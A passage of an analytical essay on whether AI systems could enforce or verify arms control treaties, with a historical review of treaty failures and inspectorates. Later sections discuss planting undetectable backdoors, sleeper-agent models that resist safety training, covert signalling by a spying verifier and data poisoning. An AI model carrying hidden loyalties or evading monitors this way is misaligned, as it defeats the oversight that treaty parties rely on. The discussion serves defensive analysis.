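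B could also wait until it got its money back and then attack. Patell and Guest think computer chips might work better than money. B could keep many of its AI chips in a third country indefinitely and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if B broke its promise.

But a state strong enough to crush its rival might take its stake back. If B had an even chance of doing so, the required stakes would double. The host could make this harder by destroying the chips at the first sign of an attack, since B would then have to strike A and the host at once. However, a false alarm would destroy the chips of a state that had done nothing wrong.

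Patell and Guest also consider doing without a custodian, for example by having a mechanism cut the power to B's military data centres if it detects that B has attacked. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a somewhat similar rule. After a formal complaint of serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted within a set period to keep them lifted. The vote could correct a mistake. A similar override for the data centres could do the same, but a powerful B might take control of it.

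### Whether the promise survives a change of machine

All these devices depend on B still using the system that A inspected. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes this weakness in commitments based on code. B could attach a cryptographic proof to each decision to show that the declared model had made it. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reported that this was possible for models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but added 10 to 20 times the normal running time. Most systems in use relied instead on detecting and penalising cheats, which works badly when a rare breach brings an enormous gain, as a successful surprise attack might.

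B could also retrain the agents or, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out, shut them down. Whether a shutdown breaks the promise depends on what B promised. If B promised not to attack, and its forces cannot operate without their AI agents, shutting the agents down keeps the promise. But if human officers can still do the agents' work, they can carry out the orders the agents refuse. If B promised to share its income from AI, shutting down the agents that make the payments breaks the promise.

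Replacement is harder to deal with, because AI systems already help to build their successors. A system that would never help B attack might still help B build one that would. Patell and Guest call this the succession problem. They suggest a possible solution in which each system helps only with successors that carry the same guarantee, including the rule about successors. But if the guarantee had a 99 per cent chance of surviving each replacement, it would have about a 61 per cent chance of surviving 50 replacements and a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100. At 99.9 per cent per replacement, those chances would be about 95 and 90 per cent. A could improve these odds by inspecting each new generation, if it had a reliable way to check that the guarantee was still there.

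This rule also creates a safety risk, because it would deliberately make some of an AI system's goals very hard to change, even if developers found that those goals were wrong and wanted to correct them. The rule also would not cover everything the AI helped to invent. A harmless system could contribute to research that people later turned into a weapon, and a guarantee strict enough to prevent this might block much useful science.

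The agents would also eventually face a case that the treaty's drafters had not foreseen. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider having them follow the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires a treaty to be interpreted in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its words in light of their context and the treaty's purpose. AI is already fairly good at producing legal arguments. In 2025, AI-written submissions to a leading international law competition received average to superior scores, although the judges found their substantive analysis weak. But when the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis tested language models on unwritten international law, the models described the correct method and then failed to apply it. A therefore could not simply trust such an agent's explanation of its decision.

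Under the convention, interpreters must also consider how the parties have applied the treaty since signing it. B could exploit this by filling the internet with false accounts of what the parties have done. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least 33 per cent of the time. A treaty could protect its agents by restricting them to an authenticated record.

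Even with the same record, A's and B's agents might disagree. A government's lawyers often look for the most favourable reading they can defend, and each government would probably want its agents to do the same. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest a tribunal of human judges, which could rule on hypothetical cases. That would give both sides' agents one answer to follow, but much of the treaty's meaning would depend on who chose the judges.

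### When the promise holds too well

Even if all these problems were solved, A and B could bind themselves to a mistake. Suppose their treaty limits each to 100,000 drones, and thirty years later a third state threatens A but not B. A would need more drones, but B could refuse to raise the limit or demand the border province in return. A right to withdraw would help A but weaken the promise.

States might also commit too early, because the first to commit can often get better terms. In the program game, A could publish a program that builds 40 per cent of the time if B always holds back, and always builds otherwise. B's best reply is to always hold back, which gets it 2.4. If B published the mirror-image program at the same moment, both states would build and each get 2. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which one AI agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains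 from cooperation.

Machines could make threats as believable as promises. For example, A might threaten to disable B's power grid unless B gives up the province, which is worth 30 to B. If A did so, B would lose 60, and A would lose 40 when B retaliated. B can ignore the threat today because A would have no reason to carry it out after B refused. If A handed the decision to a machine that it could not stop, B would lose 60 by refusing and only 30 by giving in, so it would give in. B could protect itself by committing first never to yield. But if each side committed before learning what the other had done, A's machine would disable the grid and both would suffer. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI commitments could enable this kind of extortion and brinkmanship, and leave nobody able to intervene when the stakes are high.

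Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues also distinguish devices that one party can set up alone from those that need everyone's consent. A treaty could allow only the second kind, which would exclude machines that threaten B, since B would never agree to them. Breaches would be easier to detect than a hidden missile factory, because a threat works only if the victim knows about it, but the machine might already be running by the time the victim finds out.

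Consent may not mean much if one side is desperate. Patell and Guest note that a state's ability to bind itself could help its rivals coerce it into commitments. A defeated country can now sign a harsh peace and hope to escape it later, as Germany did after the First World War. If machines would enforce the terms forever, its leaders might keep fighting.

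## How long arms control agreements have lasted

A treaty that nobody could leave might trap a state in terms it could not live with, but governments have usually found a way out of the arms control agreements they signed. Some cheated, some gave notice and left, and some let the agreement expire. Better verification would have helped with some of these failures much more than with others.

### Eleven agreements since 1922

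| Agreement | In force | How states checked it | How it ended or suffered damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington and London naval treaties | 1923–1936 | Own intelligence; no inspections | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Antarctic Treaty (no military bases or nuclear tests) | Since 1961 | Inspections anywhere, at any time | No withdrawals |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (no new nuclear-armed states) | Since 1970 | IAEA inspections | Iraq cheated; North Korea cheated and announced its exit in 2003 |
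| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | Satellites | The United States withdrew |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | No inspections | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Satellites, plus inspections until 2001 | Russia built a banned missile; the United States withdrew |
| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty (limits on tanks, artillery and aircraft) | Since 1992 | Inspections and exchanges of data | Russia stopped taking part in 2007 and left in 2023; NATO members then suspended it |
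| Landmine ban | Since 1999 | Members' own reports | Five European members gave notice in 2025 |
| Open Skies Treaty (unarmed observation flights) | Since 2002 | The flights themselves | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
| New START (long-range nuclear weapons) | 2011–2026 | Satellites, data and up to 18 inspections a year | Inspections stopped in 2020; the treaty expired |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2025 | IAEA inspections | The United States left in 2018; Iran then exceeded the limits |

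These agreements are famous, and the United States was involved in nearly all of them, so a failure rate calculated from them would not be reliable. The five that have ended completely each lasted less than 32 years.

Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. The United States left the ABM Treaty while Russia was complying with it, and left the nuclear deal with Iran while Iran was complying. Perkovich suggests that cheating may look less risky to a government that faces no rival parties, independent groups or free press. Monitoring would therefore do more to restrain Russia than the United States.

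### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing or keeping germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and medicines. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons accident, and the United States asked for an explanation in 1980. Outside scientists disagreed about the cause for more than a decade.

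Insiders provided the proof. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described it in more detail. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its laboratories, but the visits stopped within a few years and never included the main military ones.

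Better analysis alone would not have exposed the programme much sooner, because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records of the Sverdlovsk victims. When American scientists finally mapped the victims, they found that nearly all had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Seeing this pattern did not require advanced AI, and an AI verifier would also have needed the records or access to the plant.

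In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated over a system of inspections, but the convention still has no inspectors. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not reliably catch cheats and would expose its biodefence work and companies' secrets. This is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

### How the INF Treaty ended

By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Russia later resented the ban because countries outside the treaty could still build such missiles. *Arms Control*, a brief by Edelman (2021) for the defence research institute CSBA, describes a 2007 meeting at which the Russian defence minister told his American counterpart that Russia wanted the missiles in its south and east to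 counter Iran, Pakistan and China. The two governments proposed opening the treaty to all countries, but none would join. Around 2008 Russia apparently decided to develop banned missiles without leaving the treaty.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had ended in 2001, as the two sides had agreed at the start, so the United States had to find Russia's breach by other means. In 2018 its intelligence chief, Dan Coats, explained how Russia had disguised the tests of its 9M729 missile. Russia first flew it well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test could look legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

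In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations too. American officials pressed the issue for more than five years under two presidents, without success, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned.

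An earlier violation, a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that broke the ABM Treaty, ended differently. The United States discovered the radar in 1983. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty and negotiated the INF Treaty while the dispute continued. The Soviet Union admitted the breach in 1989, which Dodge attributes to political change in Moscow, not American pressure. The United States had detected both violations, but only the Soviet government in the Krasnoyarsk case wanted better relations badly enough to back down.

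### New START and what has replaced it

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its initial term was ten years, and it allowed one extension of up to five, which the two countries used in 2021, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* explains.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to restart them. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, though it said it would keep to the limits. Remote sensors could have kept working through the pandemic, but Russia could have switched them off when it suspended participation.

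In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without limits for the first time in more than half a century (Associated Press, 2026). Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and one of his officials called for limits on all Russian nuclear weapons and for action on China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament talks at that stage.

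No treaty has replaced New START. A week after it expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would keep to the treaty's limits as long as the United States did. In late September, the Kremlin said negotiations should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limiting arsenals in the declaration, but noted that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and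 Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

Russia could easily break its promise, and its compliance is hard to check because satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads inside each missile. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, warned the Senate that if the United States began to expand its arsenal, Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could.

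### The landmine ban

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. They left because they feared Russia, which had never joined the treaty, and did not accuse other members of cheating.

The Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, does not let a member complete its withdrawal while it is at war. Ukraine, which was at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. Russia had suspended the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty in 2007. Neither treaty provides for suspension, but that did little to restrain either country when it thought its security was at stake.

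### How often states leave treaties

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from treaties between three or more states from 1945 to 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Of the 5,416 such treaties concluded since the Second World War, 3.5 per cent had at least one withdrawal. The share was 14 per cent for treaties from 1945–49, partly because states had had longer to leave them.

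Averell Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations* (2023), counted 572 exits from 1945 to 2010, compared with 74,255 ratifications. His exit total is far lower than Helfer's, perhaps partly because he counted only cases in which one state left while others remained bound. Helfer also included routine changes, such as leaving an old labour convention on joining its replacement.

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports 387 withdrawals from 534 international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. The rate has not risen, despite recent headlines. States carried out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave, and about half of those that left later returned. States losing power were more likely to leave, which fits Fearon's reasoning about preventive war, that a declining state has a reason to act before its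 bargaining position gets worse.

These figures make treaties look sturdier than the arms control record does, for several reasons:

- Most of the treaties concern matters such as trade, labour or the environment, where a state risks much less by staying in.
- States tend to sign treaties they already expect to keep.
- Helfer and Schmidt left out treaties between two states, such as New START. The organisation data leave out all treaties without a permanent secretariat, as the two researchers explain in an article for Good Authority, a political science site.
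- None of the counts includes secret cheating. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention for its whole life as a member and never appears as a withdrawal.

How long an agreement lasts also depends on how many members it has. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that withdrawals do not generally end an organisation, but that a founding member's exit can hasten its end. A treaty between two rivals has only two members, both founders, so it ends if either withdraws.

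Schmidt found that in the seven years after a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with it. States outside the treaty did not react in this way. A penalty of that size might discourage a careless exit, but it would hardly restrain a government that feared for its survival.

Governments could write treaties with no exit, but Helfer argues that exit clauses encourage more states to join and to accept demanding terms, though they also make the treaty less reliable. Most arms control treaties compromise by allowing a state to leave only if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

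The evidence on whether stricter treaties make states more likely to leave is mixed. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a University of Washington dissertation, found that states were more likely to leave treaties that were precise or that handed decisions to an outside body, while procedures for settling disputes might make exit less likely. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no link between an organisation's authority and withdrawals. A treaty run by AI verifiers would be precise and would delegate many decisions, so if the dissertation is right, states might be more likely to leave it.

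### Whether monitoring makes ceasefires last

Ceasefires offer a more direct test because the parties have just been at war. Virginia Page Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) examined 48 ceasefires from wars between states after 1946. Peace lasted longer after stronger agreements, particularly those with demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers or joint commissions to settle disputes. This held after Fortna accounted for other factors that affect how long peace lasts.

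Comparing how long ceasefires last under stronger and weaker terms can mislead in either direction. Belligerents who already want peace may accept stronger terms, which would make the terms look more effective than they are. But outsiders may also send peacekeepers to the most dangerous borders, which would make peacekeeping look less effective than it is. The sample is also small, and several of the ceasefires come from the same wars.

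Besides monitoring, peacekeepers may stand between the armies and calm local disputes. The study is therefore good evidence that an agreement's design matters, but weaker evidence that better information alone would make peace last.

### How many failures better verification could have prevented

Ten of the eleven agreements in the table have ended or been seriously damaged. They can be sorted by main failure, although some belong in more than one row.

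| Main failure | Agreements | Could better verification have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Others did not detect the cheating, or could not prove it | Biological Weapons Convention | Probably, with access to laboratories |
| Others detected the cheating but did not stop it | INF Treaty; Non-Proliferation Treaty (North Korea) | Perhaps, if an earlier warning had brought a stronger response |
| A member left openly or stopped taking part | Naval treaties; ABM Treaty; Conventional Forces in Europe; Open Skies; Iran deal; landmine ban | Mostly not |
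| The agreement expired | New START | No |

Better verification might therefore have directly prevented one to three of the ten failures. The true share of undetected cheating is probably higher, because the table cannot include violations that nobody discovered.

Violations could go undetected even when an agreement limited ships. Germany declared that its battleship *Bismarck* displaced 35,000 tons, but the real figure was 41,700. According to Dodge, the British Admiralty began to realise this only after sinking the ship in 1941 and questioning the survivors. Modern imaging would probably have exposed the lie, but knowing the ship's true size would not have stopped Hitler.

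North Korea shows more clearly that detecting a violation doesn't always stop it. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that the country's declared plutonium production did not match their samples. Years of talks, aid and threats followed, but North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Similarly, Dodge quotes the British politician Philip Noel-Baker as saying that the inspection system in Germany after the First World War "was never enforced" after 1925.

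Egel and Vaynman praised the automatic penalties in the Iran deal's "snapback" rule because they allowed the other parties to punish a breach without abandoning the agreement. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and United Nations sanctions returned the following month. Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions, and in October Iran declared that the deal was over. The rule worked as written but could not make every power apply the sanctions or bring Iran back into compliance. It also provided no remedy against the United States, which had left the deal first.

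Weak verification might still have contributed to the open departures by increasing distrust. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues never believed President Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States was giving up germ weapons. Inspections might have persuaded them, or at least deprived the programme's supporters of an excuse. American critics of the Iran deal also complained that its inspections were too weak.

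However, this argument does not explain most of the departures. Japan left the naval treaties because it wanted a fleet as large as Britain's or America's. The United States left the ABM Treaty to build defences against countries such as North Korea. It cited Russian violations when it left Open Skies, but Russia was openly restricting flights over places such as Kaliningrad, so detecting the violations did not require better sensors. Even in the Iran case, inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

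Countries outside the agreement also contributed heavily to several failures. Russia wanted missiles to counter China, the United States wanted China included in whatever followed New START, and the states leaving the landmine ban feared Russia. Even if two rivals could each prove perfect compliance, either might still leave an agreement because of a third country.

### The agreements that have survived

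The Antarctic Treaty has lasted 65 years, and no member has withdrawn. It allows the countries that run it to inspect any station, ship or aircraft there at any time, more access than most arms control treaties have provided. States could accept this because they had almost no military secrets in Antarctica and little reason to fight over it. The treaty also set aside their competing claims to territory. It is good evidence that states can keep weapons out of a region before they depend on having them there. That may be encouraging for an early agreement on a new kind of AI weapon, but it is weak evidence about whether states would give up weapons they already rely on.

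An older agreement, made in 1817 by Britain and the United States to limit their warships on the Great Lakes, has survived without inspectors. The United States gave notice to end the limits in 1864, when relations were bad during its civil war, but withdrew the notice a few months later. The agreement has lasted longer than the rivalry it was meant to control, as Gray would have expected.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better example for the optimists, because it has lasted 56 years among states that include bitter rivals. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Members made the treaty permanent in 1995. Its inspections have also improved. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a large nuclear weapons programme, some of it at a site they had regularly visited. The IAEA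 then gained new powers to look for undeclared nuclear work in countries that agree to this.

But the treaty requires most of its members to forgo weapons they never had, while letting five great powers keep theirs. Many of the members without nuclear weapons also rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. India, Israel and Pakistan wanted nuclear weapons enough to stay out, and all three built them.

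## Who controls the inspectors and the AI systems they use

The IAEA checks whether members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty are keeping their promises. Governments sit on its board, fund it and decide whether its inspectors may enter their territory. Other international inspectorates depend on governments similarly, so even inspectors with excellent equipment can fail for political reasons. One party may capture the inspectors, secretly using them for its own purposes by changing what they report or using their access to spy. Findings may be politicised, so that governments believe or reject them according to which side they support. A powerful state may also abolish the inspectorate by ending its mandate.

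### Spies on the Iraq inspections

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. UNSCOM borrowed many of its inspectors from national governments. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

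Iraq obstructed many inspections, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam was protecting himself. His palaces were big enough to hide a weapons programme, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing Iraq's weapons programmes, also ran his personal security, so inspectors who questioned its staff could have learned how to get past his guards. Almost all the obstruction involved sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

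Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence agencies still concluded in 2002 that the work was continuing. They had little direct evidence, but Iraq had hidden its earlier work so well that they did not expect to find much.

Coe and Vaynman think Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections if they had carried no risk to the regime, and that this would have prevented the 2003 war. The second claim is harder to accept. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998. New UN inspectors arrived in November 2002, searched some of the palaces and found no active programme, but the United States still invaded in March 2003.

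Nobody has shown that the spies altered UNSCOM's findings. The damage came from what they did with its access.

### The chemical weapons watchdog

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects members of the treaty banning those weapons. In 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget, accused its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, of mismanagement. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstaining. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty, because OPCW inspections there would have weakened the case for an invasion. An international labour tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back. Whatever the American motive, the vote gave later directors-general reason to think they could lose their jobs if a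 major funder opposed them.

The OPCW's investigations in Syria divided its members further. In April 2018 an attack on Douma, near Damascus, killed 43 people. The OPCW reported the following year that the weapon was probably chlorine. Leaked documents then showed that an OPCW engineer thought the two gas cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from the air, which would make the Syrian air force less likely to be responsible. The OPCW had left this assessment out of its report.

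Russia and Syria treated the leak as proof that the report was false, while Western governments continued to support the OPCW. An OPCW inquiry found that the two former inspectors behind the complaints had not seen all the evidence. In 2023 a second OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinders, but Russia rejected that conclusion too.

The second investigation dealt with the engineer's objection at length but changed few governments' positions, which suggests that they weren't disagreeing only about the evidence. The OPCW had also made itself easier to attack by not publishing the dissenting assessment. An AI verifier could avoid that mistake by publishing the strongest evidence against its conclusion, but hostile governments could still reject the conclusion.

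### The veto that closed the North Korea panel

From 2009 a panel of eight experts, including one from Russia and one from China, reported to the Security Council on breaches of its sanctions against North Korea. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's annual renewal, while China abstained and the other thirteen members voted for it. The panel had been looking into reports that Russia was obtaining North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. It closed at the end of April, though the sanctions stayed in force.

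Later that year the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up a replacement. It has published detailed findings, but neither Russia nor China belongs to it, so both can dismiss those findings as the work of their opponents.

One veto could close the panel because its mandate expired unless the Council voted to renew it. If the mandate had continued until the Council voted to end it, Russia could not have closed the panel alone, and any other permanent member could have vetoed a resolution to end it. The snapback rule in the Iran deal used a similar default. UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. A treaty could also make an AI verifier's mandate continue by default, although the verifier would still depend on states for electricity, data and access.

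### Inspections in Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its inspection agreement. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, calls this the first such finding in nearly two decades. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined the bombing.

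By the end of June the IAEA (2025) had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* explains that the law lets Iran's Supreme National Security Council block inspections until certain security conditions are met. In November the IAEA (2025) said that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but Iran did not let them into the bombed ones.

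The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA stopped all inspections in Iran that month and has since inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power station (IAEA 2026). It says it has lost "continuity of knowledge" at the sites bombed in 2025, meaning it no longer has an unbroken record of the nuclear material there.

That material includes 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), inspectors should normally verify such material every month, and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, has warned that it could be enough for ten bombs. Inspectors have not verified it since June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA still does not know exactly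 where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

In June 2026 the United States and Iran reached an accord that briefly seemed likely to restore access. Grossi welcomed its recognition of the IAEA's role (UN Geneva, *Iran-US accord*, 2026). Iran says the United States broke the accord three weeks later by resuming its attacks. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. However, China and Russia can veto any sanctions (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under American threats of attack. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

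Iran accuses the IAEA of serving Iran's enemies. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* describes Iran's claim that a politically motivated IAEA report encouraged the 2025 attacks. Iranian sources also allege that the IAEA secretly passed Iran's confidential messages to Israel, according to Ynetnews' *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*. The Israeli newspaper Israel Hayom found no concrete evidence in the first documents Iran released (*Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel*, 2025).

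There is better evidence that Iran spied on the inspectors. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) says the IAEA found conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained the agency's confidential documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. Iran's worries about secrecy are still reasonable after what happened in Iraq. The United States recently offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, which could tempt an inspector as well as an Iranian engineer.

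The two sides also disagree about why inspections have stopped. Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), argued to the board in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible" and that the IAEA had left first. The IAEA did leave first, but it says it is ready to return at short notice. Najafi also pointed out that the IAEA had never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of nuclear material. That is weak reassurance about the period since June 2025, because inspectors cannot enter the bombed sites to check whether anything is missing.

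In June 2026 the four Western governments called the IAEA's work "professional, independent, and impartial" in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). But The Jerusalem Post has reported that the United States and Israel sometimes thought Grossi was too neutral towards Iran.

ScheerPost's *The IAEA's MOSAIC Weapon* (2025), a strongly partisan article, says Iran is concerned about the influence of the American company Palantir on MOSAIC, a $50 million platform that the IAEA uses to analyse information. It quotes a verification adviser who warned that false data in the system could persuade its users "that shadows are real". Grossi has replied that inspectors draw the conclusions and AI only helps them sort information, according to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), an automated summary of a UN briefing. The software maker's nationality was enough to raise suspicion,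 although no public evidence shows that the software changed a finding.

### What changes when the verifier is an AI

Nobody can bribe an AI verifier with money or threaten its family, and states can test it on thousands of imaginary cases before they rely on it. But whoever trains it shapes every copy, so one hidden loyalty could affect every inspection under a treaty. By comparison, the CIA had to place its people on the Iraq inspections a few at a time.

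Such a loyalty might work through a backdoor, which makes a system behave normally until it receives a secret signal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a model's trainer can plant a backdoor that nobody could feasibly find by testing the model's answers. For some simple kinds of model, even full access to the internal numbers and training data would not reveal it. Both proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions. The second result does not cover the large language models that a treaty would probably use, so for those models it is only a warning about what might be possible.

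Experiments on finding and removing hidden misbehaviour in language models have had mixed results. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave only when given a particular cue, and found that ordinary safety training often failed to remove the misbehaviour. Researchers at Anthropic later detected it from the models' internal activity, but they had planted it themselves and knew what to look for. The investigators in *AuditBench*, who had to guess at hidden behaviours, missed many.

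The data an AI verifier receives matters as much as its training. False material on the internet could mislead both sides' verifiers, just as it could mislead treaty-following agents. A state could also mislead an honest verifier by choosing which satellite photographs to supply. Human inspectors already face this problem, because the IAEA uses intelligence from governments with their own aims. In 2018 Israel publicly named a warehouse in Tehran as a secret nuclear site. Inspectors checked the claim by going there, and they found traces of uranium. An AI verifier would need similar ways to check evidence from an interested party.

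### Each side trains its own

In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman said the problem would be relatively easy once AI was a mature technology, because each country could train its own verifier from textbook knowledge instead of trusting a rival's. He expects honest systems trained separately to reach the same conclusions, much as scientists of different religions agree about when the dinosaurs lived.

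This deals well with A's fear that B has corrupted the verifier. It does less about B's fear of spying, because A's verifier would have to examine B's secrets. The two states could run the verifier in a neutral data centre and let it send only one of three answers each month: "complying", "not complying" or "cannot tell". A year of these answers could in principle carry enough information to pick out one place among about 530,000. But if B is innocent, all twelve answers should be "complying". A verifier spying for A could send a message only by changing at least one of them, and B would notice. A single "cannot tell" in a year could pick out one place among only twelve, one for each month.

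Separate training also helps only if the two verifiers make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 5 per cent of violations. If their errors are independent, only 0.25 per cent of violations will get past both. If half of each verifier's errors come from a shared cause, such as the same misleading text, about 2.6 per cent will. The states could reduce this risk by using different data and suppliers, although there may not be many available.

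Above all, the technology may mature too late. States are most likely to want an AI treaty while the technology is changing quickly and one of them is ahead. The leader will not want to hand over its best model, because much of its bargaining power comes from it, and the weaker state may be unable to build one as good.

### Why exchanging source code is not enough

Shulman's interviewer suggested that the two sides could inspect all the data behind a model, then retrain it from scratch to confirm they got the same result. Shulman thought this too optimistic. People have hidden deliberate flaws in open-source software that anyone could read, and he doubted that even a record of every change and every team meeting would necessarily expose them. Retraining would confirm that the declared data produced the model, but not that the data was free of hidden flaws.

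He compared the problem to checking Windows for American backdoors. Russian or Chinese experts who found one would have good reason to stop using the software, but they could not be sure of finding them all. More records do make deception harder, because they give the deceiver more chances to make a mistake.

Shulman also pointed out that governments need better ways to detect hidden loyalties for their own protection. An army that buys AI from a contractor has to know that the contractor cannot take control of it with a code word. Governments might therefore pay for this research even if they never signed a treaty. Further training, or having several systems vote, may also disable a backdoor without anyone having to find it.

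### Cross-examining a stronger model

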